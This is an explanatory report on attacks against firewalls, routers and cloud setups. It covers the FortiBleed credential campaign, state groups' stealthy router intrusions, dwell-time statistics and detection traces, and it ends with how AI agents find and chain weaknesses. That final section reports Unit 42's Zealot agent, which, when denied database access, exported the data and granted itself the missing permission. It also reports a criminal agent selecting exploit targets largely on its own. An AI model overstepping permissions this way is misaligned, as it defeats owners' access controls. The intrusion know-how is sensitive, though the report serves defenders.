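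Much of the damage came through exposed management interfaces. Of the 46,799 hosts on Cheek's list, 30,829 (66 per cent) had SSH, the encrypted command-line service for remote administration, open on its usual port. The list contains only devices with a working login, so the share among all firewalls may differ. Cheek also found 4,109 hosts on the list with the interface on an unusual port, so an owner can't rely on changing the port to hide it.

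Passwords are harder to judge, because an account called "admin" can have an excellent password. The account names therefore don't establish SOCRadar's conclusion that most victims never renamed default accounts or changed factory passwords. SOCRadar's percentages also don't fit its total of 86,644. The most common name has 6,599 entries, given as 21.43 per cent, which implies a set of about 30,800. That matches an earlier SOCRadar count of 30,791 devices, which Arctic Wolf (2026) cites.

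CloudSEK found the same few passwords across dozens of unrelated organisations, too often for each to have chosen them independently. Shared management may partly explain this. Cheek links 232 exposed hosts to one Mexican telecoms company, and CloudSEK notes that such companies often run firewalls for many small customers under shared credentials. More worryingly, Beaumont suggests that a ransomware group broke into many of these firewalls some time ago and planted its own administrator accounts, with the same passwords everywhere. An owner can test this by checking whether anyone in the organisation created each account, because a stronger password won't fix an account that an intruder planted.

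The campaign's figures for databases also suggest that simple guessing was not the whole story. According to SpyCloud, the operators made about 2.1 billion login attempts on 163,650 Microsoft database servers, or nearly 13,000 per server, and got into two. For the firewalls they prepared only 3,639 logins per host:

320,777 hosts × 3,639 logins = 1,167,307,503 combinations

Yet they ended up with tens of thousands of working firewall logins. Database servers may have stronger passwords or lock out guessers sooner, but the difference is so large that the attackers probably already knew many of the firewall passwords. Fortinet partly agrees. According to CERT.at (2026), the company said that the attackers used credentials stolen in earlier incidents, some connected with three known software flaws, and also guessed passwords on devices with poor password habits and no second factor. Patching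 those flaws would not have changed the stolen passwords.

A second authentication factor makes a stolen password much less useful. SOCRadar reports that a run of automated VPN logins ending on 14 June produced 7,187 valid sessions. Those accounts presumably required only a password, though the run doesn't show what share of all VPN accounts they represent.

A second login factor doesn't stop every intruder. After a successful login, a device gives the user's browser a session cookie, which keeps the user logged in until the session ends. An intruder who steals the cookie can get in without the password or the second factor, and SpyCloud found that the operators had apparently captured one from a FortiGate. Accounts used by programs are also vulnerable, because a program can't type in a code from a phone. Beaumont saw such accounts among those that had exported victims' configurations.

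### What a configuration file gives away

An intruder who exports a firewall's configuration gets all its settings in one file and can study them without connecting to the network again. The file contains credentials, including those of VPN users and sometimes of an account on the organisation's directory server. It also describes the network's layout through the firewall's interfaces, addresses and routes. Because the file includes the firewall policy, the intruder can work out which computers may reach the payroll server, for example, using the same reachability analysis that helps an owner find a mistaken rule.

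Beaumont gives the most direct evidence that the FortiBleed operators took these files. At every organisation he helped, the firewall logs recorded a configuration export within the previous month. All of these organisations were already on the list, so they can't show how often it happened elsewhere. Cheek reaches the same conclusion from the dataset. It contains 1,358 hosts with private addresses, which can't be reached from the internet, and 312 entries named after internal Windows directories. He argues that both could only have come from configuration files. However, SOCRadar describes tools the operators used to get internal names from exposed remote-desktop services without logging in, so the directory names could have come from those services instead. The private addresses are harder to explain another way, though an intruder already inside a network could have recorded them.

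How useful the credentials in a stolen file are to an intruder depends on how the device stores them. A device only has to check an administrator's password, so it can keep a hash, the output of a one-way calculation, and compare hashes at each login. But a firewall that looks up staff in a directory must log in to the directory server with its own password. It has to store that password in a form it can recover, and an intruder with the file may be able to recover it too.

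Hashed passwords aren't safe either if the hash is fast to compute, because an intruder can hash guesses until one matches. Eight random lower-case letters allow about 209 billion (26⁸) passwords, and hardware that tests 10 billion guesses a second can try them all in 21 seconds. If the device uses a format that repeats the calculation 10,000 times for each guess, the same search takes about 58 hours. A longer password helps far more, because trying every combination of 14 random letters would take about 200 years even with the fast hash.

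Fortinet introduced a slower hash format, PBKDF2, in FortiOS versions 7.2.11, 7.4.8 and 7.6.1. A firewall can't convert an old hash without knowing the password, so the old hash stays until the administrator next logs in. SOCRadar adds that a hidden setting can keep a copy of it even after the upgrade. A fully patched firewall may therefore still hold a weak hash for an administrator who left years ago. CloudSEK infers from the FortiBleed operators' logs that they exploited weak hashes using about 36 rented graphics processors, which are well suited to testing password guesses.

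### Old protocols and forgotten services

SOCRadar reports that the FortiBleed operators used the firewalls' built-in capture function to watch 24 protocols, including unencrypted Telnet. They obtained readable passwords from email and database traffic and from RADIUS, a protocol that network devices use to check logins against a central server. Managing devices over encrypted SSH or HTTPS prevents this kind of theft of the devices' own passwords. Cheek found the unencrypted web port open on 12,990 hosts, but many devices use that port only to redirect visitors to the encrypted page, so fewer have a real gap.

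SOCRadar's headline figure of 110 million credentials overstates how many accounts this yielded. About 89 million of them are login records for the database system MySQL. One program may log in to its database thousands of times a day, so the total almost certainly counts many accounts repeatedly.

SNMP (Simple Network Management Protocol) lets a monitoring system read a device's state. Versions 1 and 2c have no real login. The device answers any request that includes the right community string, a shared password that travels unencrypted and that many administrators leave at "public". An intruder who can read SNMP data learns the device's model, software release, interfaces and often its neighbours, which is enough to map much of the network. A string with write permission is much more serious because it lets the intruder change settings. Version 3 adds user accounts and encryption.

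Cisco's Smart Install is even more dangerous if it stays on after installation, because it accepts instructions without a login. An intruder who can reach it can copy or replace the switch's configuration. State intruders have used both SNMP and Smart Install to collect configuration files from routers and switches. The FortiBleed data doesn't show how common either gap is, and an internet scan would find only some of the affected devices, since most switches respond only to requests from inside the network. An owner can get a much better figure by scanning the internal network.

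### Broad rules and missing logs

A broad firewall rule gives an intruder who is already inside the network more systems to reach, though it seldom lets anyone in by itself. If a rule allows the whole office network to reach every server on every port, an intruder who controls one infected laptop can try a stolen password on every server. If the rule allowed access only to the two servers the staff use, the intruder could try the password only on those two. Outsiders cannot count such rules, and companies that review firewalls see only their customers' networks.

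Missing logs give an intruder time. The firewalls' event logs recorded the exports that Beaumont found, with the name of the account that made each one. An organisation whose firewall had already overwritten those entries couldn't tell whether anyone had taken its configuration, so it would have to assume someone had and change every password in the file. The intruder can crack the passwords on their own hardware without leaving any trace with the victim, so the log of the export may be the only warning. The firewall should send its logs to a separate server, because an intruder with an administrator's login can often delete those on the device.

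### The cloud equivalents

A cloud role is a set of permissions that a person, a program or a rented machine can use. A program that makes thumbnails of product photographs needs only to read one storage area and write to another. Someone may instead give it full rights over all the company's storage, because that works at once and nobody has to find out which permissions are missing. The extra rights go unnoticed until something else goes wrong. An intruder who takes over the program then gets the customer database as well as the photographs.

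The instance metadata service often makes a small flaw in a web application much more serious. A cloud machine contacts this service to get information about itself and temporary credentials for its role. Only the machine can reach the service, but some web applications fetch addresses for visitors, for instance to preview a link. If such an application is flawed, an intruder can use it to fetch the machine's credentials. On AWS, version 2 of the service requires a session token that an intruder usually can't obtain through this kind of flaw. Machines that still accept version 1 lack this protection. The stolen credentials carry the role's permissions, so an owner who can't yet switch off version 1 can still reduce the harm by cutting those permissions.

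Anyone with the address of a public storage area can read its files without breaking in. If the files include configuration backups or passwords, the intruder gets a way into other systems too. Some storage is public on purpose, such as storage for a website's images, so the number of public storage areas is a poor measure of how many are mistakes. An open security group is the cloud version of an exposed management interface. It lets anyone on the internet try to log in to a rented machine, or to the firewall if the machine runs a vendor's firewall software.

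Prevalence figures for cloud gaps need particular care. An outsider can find open ports and public storage but can't see roles, so surveys of roles tend to come from security companies that scan their own customers' accounts. Those customers may not be typical, because they may be more careful than average or may have bought the scanner after having security problems.

### A gap the owner could not see

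An owner can correct every setting on a device and still be exposed through the maker's cloud service. GL.iNet makes travel routers and remote KVM devices, which let someone control a computer over a network as if sitting at its keyboard. Owners can manage both through the company's GoodCloud service. According to Hackaday (2026), GL.iNet found on 20 November 2026 that an attacker had used GoodCloud to install malware on some customers' devices.

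The gap was in the service's message broker, a server that passes messages between the cloud and the devices. A broker should allow each device to send and receive only its own messages. GL.iNet's settings let anyone who controlled one device on the service send forged messages to any other device whose hardware address they knew or could guess. With these messages, they could change that device's configuration and use the functions it offers to the cloud.

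An audit of the router would not have found this weak setting because it was on GL.iNet's server, which customers could not inspect. A scan from outside may also show nothing open, since a router can receive messages over a connection it opened itself. The owner's only relevant choice was whether to use cloud management, and Hackaday advises anyone who doesn't need it to turn it off. That is easy for someone with one travel router but much harder for a business that looks after hundreds of them in other people's buildings.

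GL.iNet corrected the broker and released firmware that it says removes the malware without a factory reset. For devices that may be infected, however, it still recommends installing the firmware without keeping the settings, and replacing passwords and keys. RemoteToHome Consulting, which manages a fleet of these routers, found that an upgrade that preserved settings also preserved a KVM's password file, login keys and user directory, where an intruder could have left a way back in. It also found an older, unrelated backdoor on 49 of its routers. Somebody had installed it in batches since September 2025, and nobody has worked out how.

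### Three minor gaps on one network

Intruders combine gaps that audits usually rate one at a time. Censys' *June 19 Advisory Fortinet Credential Exposure Campaign FortiBleed* (2026) describes that campaign's exposure as a combination of a reachable service, a valid login and weak login controls. Gaps that look much less serious can combine in the same way.

Take Alder, a fictional furniture company. Its staff work on an office network. A separate management network holds the switches and a backup server, which keeps copies of the payroll, the customer records and the switches' configurations. An audit finds three gaps and rates each one minor:

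- A firewall rule left over from a server move lets the office network reach the management network. The auditor reasons that everything there asks for a password.
- An old switch still has its provisioning service on and will give its configuration to any computer that can reach it. The auditor reasons that only the management network can.
- The account with which the switches save their configurations can read everything on the backup server, although it only needs to write to one folder. The auditor reasons that no person knows its password.

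Each reason is false because of one of the other gaps. An employee opens a malicious attachment, and an intruder takes control of an office computer. The leftover firewall rule lets that computer connect to the old switch, and the intruder downloads the switch's configuration. The file contains the backup account's password in recoverable form, because the switch has to log in with it every night. The same rule then lets the intruder reach the backup server, log in with that password and read the payroll. The intruder hasn't guessed a password or used a software flaw in the switch, the firewall or the server.

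Let F stand for the firewall rule, P for the provisioning service and A for the account's excessive rights. The intruder reads the payroll only if all three gaps are present:

F and P and A

Repairing any one of them breaks this route. But suppose a technician once emailed a switch configuration to a colleague, and the message is still on the office computer. Call that leaked copy L. The condition becomes:

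F and (P or L) and A

Turning off the provisioning service no longer helps, because the intruder already has the password. Correcting the firewall rule still breaks the chain, because the intruder can't reach the backup server to use the password. Limiting the account's rights also protects the payroll, but it leaves the intruder free to explore the management network. Changing the password would make the emailed copy useless, but this achieves little while the old switch still gives out its current configuration, which includes the new password.

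If Alder can make only one repair that day, it should correct the firewall rule, assuming the intruder starts from the office. If the infected computer instead belonged to an administrator and sat on the management network, the firewall rule would make no difference. With the leaked copy in circulation, only the limit on the account would then keep the payroll private.

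## How patient intruders use network devices

The FortiBleed operators targeted hundreds of thousands of firewalls and left their own files on an open server. Intruders who work for governments are often much quieter. They may take over one router, change a few lines of its configuration and keep their access for years. Investigators have described four such groups in detail. Security agencies and companies link Sandworm and Static Tundra to Russia, and Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon to China. All four are groups of people, so these cases don't establish whether AI agents have been as patient.

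### Sandworm's move to exposed devices

Sandworm is a GRU hacking group best known for destructive attacks such as the NotPetya malware. The campaign that AWS made public in December 2025 was far less visible and ran from 2021 to 2025, mainly against energy companies and other critical infrastructure in Western countries. AWS attributes it to the GRU because the intruders' servers overlapped with those of known Sandworm operations and the targets were similar. CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, says in The Record's *Russia’s GRU hackers targeting misconfigured network edge devices* that the campaign had more than 10 victim organisations.

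The group's methods changed over the years:

| Period | Products it attacked through software flaws | Misconfigured devices |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | WatchGuard firewalls | Some targeting |
| 2022–2023 | Confluence, a system for shared documents | Continued targeting |
| 2024 | Veeam backup software | Continued targeting |
| 2025 | Fewer attacks of this kind | Sustained targeting, now the main way in |

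AWS says in some places that devices "appear to be" misconfigured, but in its timeline it states this as fact. The more cautious wording is safer because AWS monitors connections to its customers' machines but doesn't manage the machines' settings.

Aaron Beardslee of the security company Securonix told The Record that defenders had caused the change by patching faster, which made flaws harder to exploit. That may be true of this group, but Volt Typhoon was using previously unknown flaws in the same period.

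During the WatchGuard attacks, Amazon's honeypots captured the program that the intruders ran on a firewall. It encrypted the firewall's configuration file, sent it to a hijacked server and deleted the encrypted copy, so a later check of the firewall would have found no stray file. The transfer would still have appeared in a record of network traffic, and a firewall rarely needs to send files to an unfamiliar server.

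In the later compromises of devices hosted at AWS, the company observed long-lasting connections between the group's addresses and customers' virtual network devices. The pattern fits a person working on the device and retrieving data. The company also observed later login attempts on the victims' online services, but did not see how the intruders got the credentials.

AWS bases its inference that Sandworm captured passing traffic partly on the timing of those attempts and the use of staff credentials. It also cites the group's history of intercepting traffic and the devices' position on the network, but these show only that the group could have captured the passwords. The passwords could also have come from configuration files, which can contain VPN users' credentials and which the group had stolen before. Packet capture is still more likely, but device owners should look for signs of both.

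The final step is the least certain. AWS's outline of the campaign ends with the intruders replaying credentials and gaining lasting access to the victims' services, but the specific replay attempts it describes were unsuccessful. Some press accounts, including The Record's, report the whole sequence as if Amazon had observed every step.

AWS doesn't publish the length of the delay, but advises customers to search long periods after any suspected compromise. Suppose an intruder enters a router in March, the owner closes the management interface in April, and somebody tries an employee's password on the company's email service in August. A search of the March and April logs would miss the attempt. The password may still work, because closing the interface didn't change it.

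The group's servers also overlapped with those of a group that the security company Bitdefender calls Curly COMrades, which hides on computers inside a network. AWS suggests that one team breaks into the edge device and another works on the computers behind it. If so, a victim might treat one intrusion as two unrelated incidents.

### Volt Typhoon's long wait

The fullest official account of Volt Typhoon is CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a 2024 advisory issued with the NSA, the FBI and other agencies. The US agencies have high confidence that the group is preparing to disrupt services such as water and power in a crisis or war, because its targets don't fit ordinary spying. China denies involvement.

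The group typically enters through a flaw in a router, firewall or VPN gateway that faces the internet. Some of these flaws already had patches, and others were unknown to the maker. The intruders then connect through the victim's VPN, as an employee working from home would.

In one example of living off the land, the intruders obtain an administrator's password and use Windows' own remote desktop feature to log in to a domain controller, the server that checks logins for the organisation's Windows computers. They copy its account database with tools that come with Windows, then try to crack the hashed passwords on their own machines. Administrators use the same tools for backups and repairs, so simple security software may not flag their use. The group also studies its victims' staff, and in some cases it may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours so as not to trigger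 an alert.

After that, the intruders do very little. But passwords change and employees leave, so to keep their access they have to steal credentials again. In one organisation they probably copied the account database from three domain controllers over four years, and in another they did so twice in nine months. These repeat visits are a defender's best chance to notice them. Windows records in its application log when a program creates or opens a copy of the database, and that log usually lasts longer on the machine than the security log.

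At one water utility, the intruders spent nine months moving between servers. They reached one that managed virtual machines and held saved login sessions for water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. CISA says the group had kept access to some victims for at least five years.

Even well-documented cases have slightly uncertain dates. SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* describes an intrusion at a small utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, which was discovered while the utility was installing monitoring equipment from the security company Dragos. Dragos says the intruders stayed for more than 300 days, from February 2023 until just before Thanksgiving, but even a stay that began on 1 February would have lasted only about 294 days.

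*Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*, published by The Record in February 2026, covers a Dragos report that says Volt Typhoon remained active through 2025. Dragos also described a second group, SYLVANITE, that breaks into utilities and hands the access to Volt Typhoon. Dragos's chief executive, Rob Lee, said there are compromised sites "we will never find", partly because small water utilities lack the means to look. Dragos sells tools and services for finding such intrusions, so some caution about its claims is reasonable, but US officials have also said that any count of victims is probably too low.

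### Routers that hide someone else's attack

In October 2026, researchers at Black Lotus Labs, part of the US telecoms company Lumen, described a relay network they call Silent Train, which Volt Typhoon had used since late 2023. The network hides where an intrusion comes from by passing the traffic through other people's devices.

A session starts at a rented server outside the United States and passes through hijacked home routers and other small devices in several countries. It exits through a hijacked device inside the United States, so the connection looks domestic to the victim. McLaughlin (2026), in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*, reports chains of up to six stages. Sessions lasted about four hours on average, and the operators could build a new chain in under two minutes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent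 Train network* (2026).

The operators got into the small devices through web management pages that were open to the internet, and removed their tools and keys after a session. A small office's router could therefore be used in an attack on a defence contractor one afternoon and look normal by the evening. Owners of larger equipment have a better chance of noticing an intrusion because it lasts longer. From early 2025, the group kept hijacked enterprise devices in use for one to three months, according to Clubic's *Pendant trois ans, des pirates chinois ont utilisé des routeurs piratés*.

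The intruders also used Silent Train to attack management systems, the central programs that control many devices at once. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) lists products from Versa, N-able, Cisco and VeloCloud among the targets. An intruder who controls such a system has an administrator's access and doesn't need to move from one computer to the next. The intruders used the products' own remote-control and file-transfer features, and in several cases erased or altered logs.

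A single victim could hardly have discovered this network from its own records, because each chain looked different. Lumen carries traffic between many networks, and its researchers eventually found a recurring pattern. Clubic reports that each model of device kept the same role. For instance, modems from the Brazilian company Intelbras were always relays in the middle, while FortiGate firewalls served as exits next to the victims. Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of organisations. Michael Horka, who led the research, warns that its findings are not "a complete census" of the group's activity.

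One of the Cisco flaws had already prompted a warning in February 2026, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners reported attacks on Cisco's Catalyst SD-WAN, a system that manages the links between an organisation's sites from a central controller. The attacks dated back to 2023. According to Computer Weekly's *Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN users targeted in series of cyber attacks*, the intruders left a characteristic trace by adding a rogue peer, a device that the system accepts as part of the network although nobody in the organisation installed it. They also seem to have downgraded the software to bring back an older flaw, so an unexplained change of version is worth investigating too.

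Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, uses one label for those intruders and another for a group that exploited the same flaw and shares much of Silent Train's infrastructure. The two reports may therefore describe different people. Finding a rogue peer is not enough to attribute an intrusion to Volt Typhoon.

### Salt Typhoon and the administrators' passwords

Salt Typhoon has mostly attacked telecoms companies, whose large routers carry other organisations' traffic. According to ITPro's *FBI warns 'indiscriminate' Salt Typhoon hacking campaign has hit organizations*, the FBI says Salt Typhoon has hit organisations in more than 80 countries. The main technical account is NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), which agencies from 13 countries issued jointly. The agencies chose not to use the name Salt Typhoon because the activity they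 investigated overlaps only partly with what companies call by that name.

The agencies say the intruders have had considerable success with publicly known flaws and "other avoidable weaknesses", and that investigators had not seen them use an unknown flaw. But the agencies also call the means of entry a critical information gap, so we can't conclude that patching would have kept the group out everywhere.

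The intruders often made several small changes to a compromised router so they could return. They added their own addresses to the list of those allowed to connect, opened remote login on unusual ports, created accounts, and added login keys. They set up tunnels to carry data out, and sometimes configured the router to copy passing traffic to another connection. Some Cisco devices can run a small, separate Linux system, and the intruders worked inside it because few owners monitor it.

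One case in the advisory shows how two minor weaknesses can expose the logins of a network's administrators. Many organisations check these logins at a central server using a protocol called TACACS+, which encrypts its messages with a secret that the router and the server share. The intruders recorded this traffic with the router's built-in capture function. In at least one case, the router's configuration file held the shared secret in an old format that anyone can reverse. An intruder with both the recording and the configuration file could decrypt the logins away from the router, without guessing any passwords. Defenders stopped the intruders before they could go further, so the advisory describes the theft of more accounts only as their likely aim.

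In other intrusions, the group changed the login server's address on the router to one it controlled, so administrators' login attempts went there. This change is visible in the router's configuration, whereas a packet capture may leave only a file, which the intruder can delete.

The agencies warn that the intruders often break into mail servers or administrators' accounts to watch for signs that they have been discovered. If the security team discusses a suspicious router by ordinary email, the intruders may read it. Splunk's *Static Tundra Analysis & CVE-2018-0171 Detection Guide* cites a finding by Cisco Talos that the group's access lasted more than three years in some cases.

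### Static Tundra's store of configurations

Cisco Talos links Static Tundra to Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service, and says the group has operated for more than a decade. Since at least 2021 it has exploited a flaw in Cisco's Smart Install feature. Cisco issued a patch in 2018, but devices remain exposed if nobody installed it or turned the feature off, and many of them are now too old to receive updates. Salt Typhoon has used the same flaw, so an intruder's use of it is weak evidence of who they are.

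The group also gets in through SNMP, sometimes with obvious community strings, such as "public", that let it change settings. An SNMP request doesn't require a connection to be set up first, so the intruders can forge the sender's address. A rule that accepts SNMP only from the monitoring server may therefore let a forged request through.

Once inside, the intruders copy the configuration and may create accounts or extra community strings. They find neighbouring devices with a built-in command instead of a noisy network scan. They have used tunnels to divert interesting traffic to their own servers, and changed TACACS+ settings in a way that hinders remote logging. Talos also reports that, besides built-in features, they have used an older implant called SYNful Knock, which is altered Cisco firmware that survives a restart.

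Cisco Talos believes that the group collects configurations in bulk and uses them later, as the Russian government's priorities change. For example, its operations against Ukrainian organisations escalated when the war with Russia began. The group may already hold the network layout and passwords of an organisation that doesn't interest it today. It doesn't need to stay inside the network in the meantime, so a search of the organisation's devices may find no intruder. Changing passwords and keys that appeared in an old configuration is therefore useful even if the device now looks clean.

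### Why each step is hard to see

The four groups have different aims but similar methods. They enter through an ordinary weakness, use the device's own functions, collect credentials, change little and wait.

The break-in is easy to miss because strangers probe every public address all day. An intruder who uses a stolen password appears in the log as one successful login among the administrators' own. An exploit may leave no trace in the log, or only a crash that looks like a fault.

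Intruders' use of built-in functions is hard to detect because engineers use the same functions for legitimate work. An engineer might run a packet capture, for example, to find the cause of dropped calls. Defenders need to know who started the capture and why, but the device records at most an account name. CISA notes that many organisations have no baseline of normal activity to compare it with. Tunnels make intruders harder to identify, because the device may record an outsider's actions as coming from a local address.

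Copying traffic doesn't interrupt anyone's work. Any later login uses the correct password, so the victim may have no failed attempts to investigate.

A small change is hard to find in a configuration of several thousand lines, and Salt Typhoon sometimes cleared logs and changed the stored configuration back. Waiting between steps also makes the events harder to connect. Someone who saw a new account, a packet capture and an unusual email login in one afternoon would probably connect them. If they happen months apart, three different people may deal with them, and the log of the first event may already be gone.

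To return to a device later, a patient intruder needs an account, a key, a tunnel, an altered rule or a password that still works. All of these except the password can leave traces on the device. Volt Typhoon relies mainly on valid passwords, which makes it especially hard to find by inspecting devices alone.

### How long intrusions last

The median dwell time in Mandiant's 2025 cases was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage it was 122 days, and Kutscher gives the same figure for North Koreans hired as remote IT workers under false pretences. BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that espionage groups install on network appliances, stayed in place for an average of 393 days, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026).

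The overall median is low partly because many criminals announce themselves. Attackers informed the victim in 44 per cent of ransomware cases. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days to more espionage and North Korean cases, so the rise doesn't show that defenders became slower at finding any one kind of intruder.

A median also doesn't show how long the longest cases lasted. If nine hypothetical intrusions lasted 2, 3, 5, 9, 14, 20, 40, 122 and 393 days, the median would be the middle value, 14 days. It would still be 14 days if the longest intrusion had lasted five years.

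More importantly, an intrusion's dwell time can't be measured until somebody finds it, so the published median leaves out intruders who are still hidden. If four more are hidden in other networks, and each has already been there for more than 40 days, the median of all 13 cases is 40 days rather than 14.

The same effect leaves the longest stays out of the records. Suppose intruders enter 100 networks on the same day, and each year defenders find 20 per cent of the intrusions still hidden. They find 20 in the first year and 16 in the second. After two years, every recorded dwell time is two years or less, while 64 intrusions continue. If the rate stays the same, about 33 will still be hidden after five years, since 100 × 0.8^5 ≈ 33. The quietest intruders are presumably harder to find than average, which would make the recorded cases even less representative.

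Short log retention can also make investigators greatly underestimate how long an intruder was present, because they may count from the earliest surviving trace. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days. If an intruder has been present for 393 days, the logs from the first 303 are gone, probably including the record of how the intruder got in.

Victims found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 cases, up from 43 per cent. An outside body told them in 34 per cent, and the attackers told them in the rest. An unexpected warning from a telecoms company or government agency is therefore worth investigating properly, even if the organisation's own monitoring shows nothing.

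### Traces worth checking

Each trace below can have an innocent cause, so the useful question is whether anyone can account for it.

| Trace | Where to look | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained change to an access rule, route or login server | Running and saved configurations, compared with the approved copy | An urgent repair that nobody recorded |
| New account, login key or SNMP string | Configuration and login server | A contractor's access |
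| New tunnel or network peer | Configuration and traffic records | A link to a new branch |
| Packet-capture file or copied traffic | Device storage, configuration and command logs | An engineer tracing a fault |
| Remote login on an unusual port | Scan of the device | An old attempt to hide the service |
| Administrative login from an odd address, or from one router to another | Login server's records | An administrator working while travelling |
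| Missing or unusually sparse logs | Central log server | A fault or a restart |
| Unexpected software version or altered firmware | Device, compared with the maker's published values | A failed upgrade |
| Staff logins or attempts long after a device compromise | Logs of email, VPN and other services | An employee using an old laptop |

Comparing the device's configuration with an approved copy is probably the best place to start, because it doesn't depend on old logs. The approved copy must come from somewhere other than the device, or it may already contain the intruder's changes. Cisco Talos advises organisations to store configurations centrally and never to treat the device as the authoritative source for its own settings.

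Lists of suspicious addresses vary in usefulness. One server in the Sandworm campaign was in use for about two and a half years, so its address is worth searching for in old logs. AWS cautions against blocking such addresses automatically, because they belong to legitimate servers the group hijacked. Silent Train's operators abandoned hijacked home routers after each session, so a list of those addresses soon goes out of date. Addresses of the enterprise devices they kept for one to three months are more useful. The network's domestic exits also weaken the common check for "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two distant places within a short time.

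A better way to check an administrative login is to ask the person named in the log. If the log shows that Maria changed a firewall rule on Tuesday and Maria says she didn't, the address the login came from hardly matters. This works only if each administrator has a separate account. If they share an "admin" login, each can assume that a colleague made the change. A baseline of normal VPN use helps to decide which logins to ask about. *CISA, UK NCSC Warn of China-Linked Covert Cyber Networks in New Advisory* (Jamison, 2026) reports that CISA and its British counterpart recommended such a baseline in April 2026.

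Missing log entries can also be evidence of an intruder. If a router that normally sends 2,000 entries a day suddenly sends 50, it may have a fault, or someone may have turned off part of its logging. A central server can raise an alarm when the entries stop, but only if someone has set it to check for them.

If investigators find that an intruder controlled a device, they then have to check the accounts whose passwords passed through it or were stored on it. In the earlier example of the router compromised in March, they would check those accounts' logins from March onwards, including logins to services unrelated to the router, and keep watching the accounts until every exposed password has been changed.

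## How an agent looks for a gap and decides what to do with it

In those four campaigns, a person had to choose at each router whether to copy the configuration, follow a link to a neighbouring device or leave. An autonomous agent makes such choices itself, basing each one on the result of its last action. A conventional vulnerability scanner also sends requests and reads responses, but its developers decide before the scan what it will send and what each response will mean.

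### From a goal to a tested guess

Suppose an agent has to find out whether outsiders can administer any of a company's network devices. The model first has to break this goal into questions that its tools can answer, such as which addresses belong to the company, which of them respond, and what kind of device is behind each one. It chooses each check based on earlier results. If an address returns a firewall's login page, the model may check which release the firewall runs and skip the checks meant for web servers. A scanner runs the same checks on every address. This is thorough, and two scans of an unchanged network should give nearly the same report, whereas two runs of an agent might not.

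A scanner identifies a product by comparing the response with signatures, which are stored patterns such as a product name followed by a version number. If the maker has reworded the login page, the signature may not match and the scanner reports nothing. A language model can often still recognise the product from the page's wording or the name in the certificate, but it can also name the wrong product in equally confident language.

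The model then compares its findings with documentation, which it can recall from training or look up. For example, a vendor's advisory may describe a flaw that affects one release, but only on devices with the VPN service turned on. Many scanners report the flaw based on the release number alone. An agent can read the condition and check whether it holds on this device. A scanner can do that too if its author wrote a test for it, so the agent's advantage is greatest where nobody has written one.

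The model now has a guess, perhaps that the device is an old branch firewall with its VPN service still running. It tests the guess, for example by requesting the VPN login page. If no page appears, the model can drop the idea or look for another explanation, whereas a scanner records the negative result and goes on to the next signature.

Agent frameworks often divide this work. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) tested a recent version of PentestGPT, a framework for penetration testing. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In this version, one model, the Supervisor, chooses a single task, such as mapping a service or testing a guess. A second model, the Executor, carries it out with the available tools. Ordinary program code checks that the task is within scope and accepts a finding only if it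 is copied exactly from real tool output. The code stores every accepted finding in a database, but before each decision the Supervisor sees only some of them, mainly recent findings and those that its open tasks depend on.

### Putting findings together

An agent can use one finding to reach the next, whereas a scanner would report Alder's three minor gaps separately. To test this, Unit 42, the threat research group of the US security company Palo Alto Networks, built an agent system called Zealot and ran it in an isolated Google Cloud environment with planted weaknesses. The researchers told Zealot to steal sensitive data from a database and gave it no further directions.

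Zealot has a supervising agent and three specialists, for networks, web applications and cloud services. The network specialist found a connected network with a web application on it. The application specialist used a flaw in that application to obtain the machine's temporary credentials from the metadata service. The cloud specialist used those credentials to list the available datasets and picked one labelled "production". The agent was denied permission to read the database directly, but it could still export the data to a new storage area. When it found that it couldn't read that area either, it gave itself the missing permission.

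As with Alder, breaking one link in such a chain stalls the operation only when there is no other route. Unit 42 concludes that breaking any single link is enough. In its own tests, though, the first account that Zealot captured had limited permissions, so the supervisor sent the network specialist back to scan a connected network, where the agents found a second account with much broader permissions. An owner who had limited only the first account would still have lost the data. The planted weaknesses guaranteed that a route existed, but an ordinary network may not have one.

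### The 84 Langflow servers

Unit 42's report of July 2026 is a rare account of an agent making these decisions during a real criminal campaign. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* dates the report to 30 July. The operator, a Chinese-speaking hacker, used Telegram to instruct an agent that combined a DeepSeek model with the open-source framework Hermes. In response to one message, the agent started a file server in the operator's home folder. This exposed the operation's keys, target lists and session logs to the internet, where Unit 42 found them.

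In one session on 7 May, the agent began with a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building automated workflows. It downloaded a published exploit and used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected systems, to find 84 Langflow servers. A script that came with the exploit checked the list and flagged one server as vulnerable. The exploit worked only if the server logged visitors in automatically or had a workflow open to the public, but this server did neither.

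A scanner's report would have ended with the flagged server, but the agent also considered why the attack had failed and whether Langflow was worth more effort. It noted that there were few servers and guessed that the number it could exploit was "probably 0". That inference was weak because the agent dismissed all 84 servers after looking closely at three at most. Unit 42 describes one vulnerable server, and the agent's own note mentions three.

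The agent then compared how widely people used products from ten families and searched GitHub for recent exploits, sorted by popularity. It chose n8n, another workflow tool, partly because an exploit for it had 258 stars, which are similar to bookmarks. FOFA listed 647,017 n8n installations worldwide, 25,209 of them in China. The agent sampled about 100 of the Chinese installations, checked the versions of roughly 40, and found three running vulnerable releases. The exploit needed a form that accepted file uploads without a login. One of the three servers had forms, but they all required a login. The recovered record ends after the agent scanned more than 50 other servers and found no public form.

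None of the agent's attempts led to a confirmed break-in. Unit 42 recovered no operator instructions beyond the initial task. This suggests that the agent made these choices alone, though the operator may have sent messages that weren't preserved.

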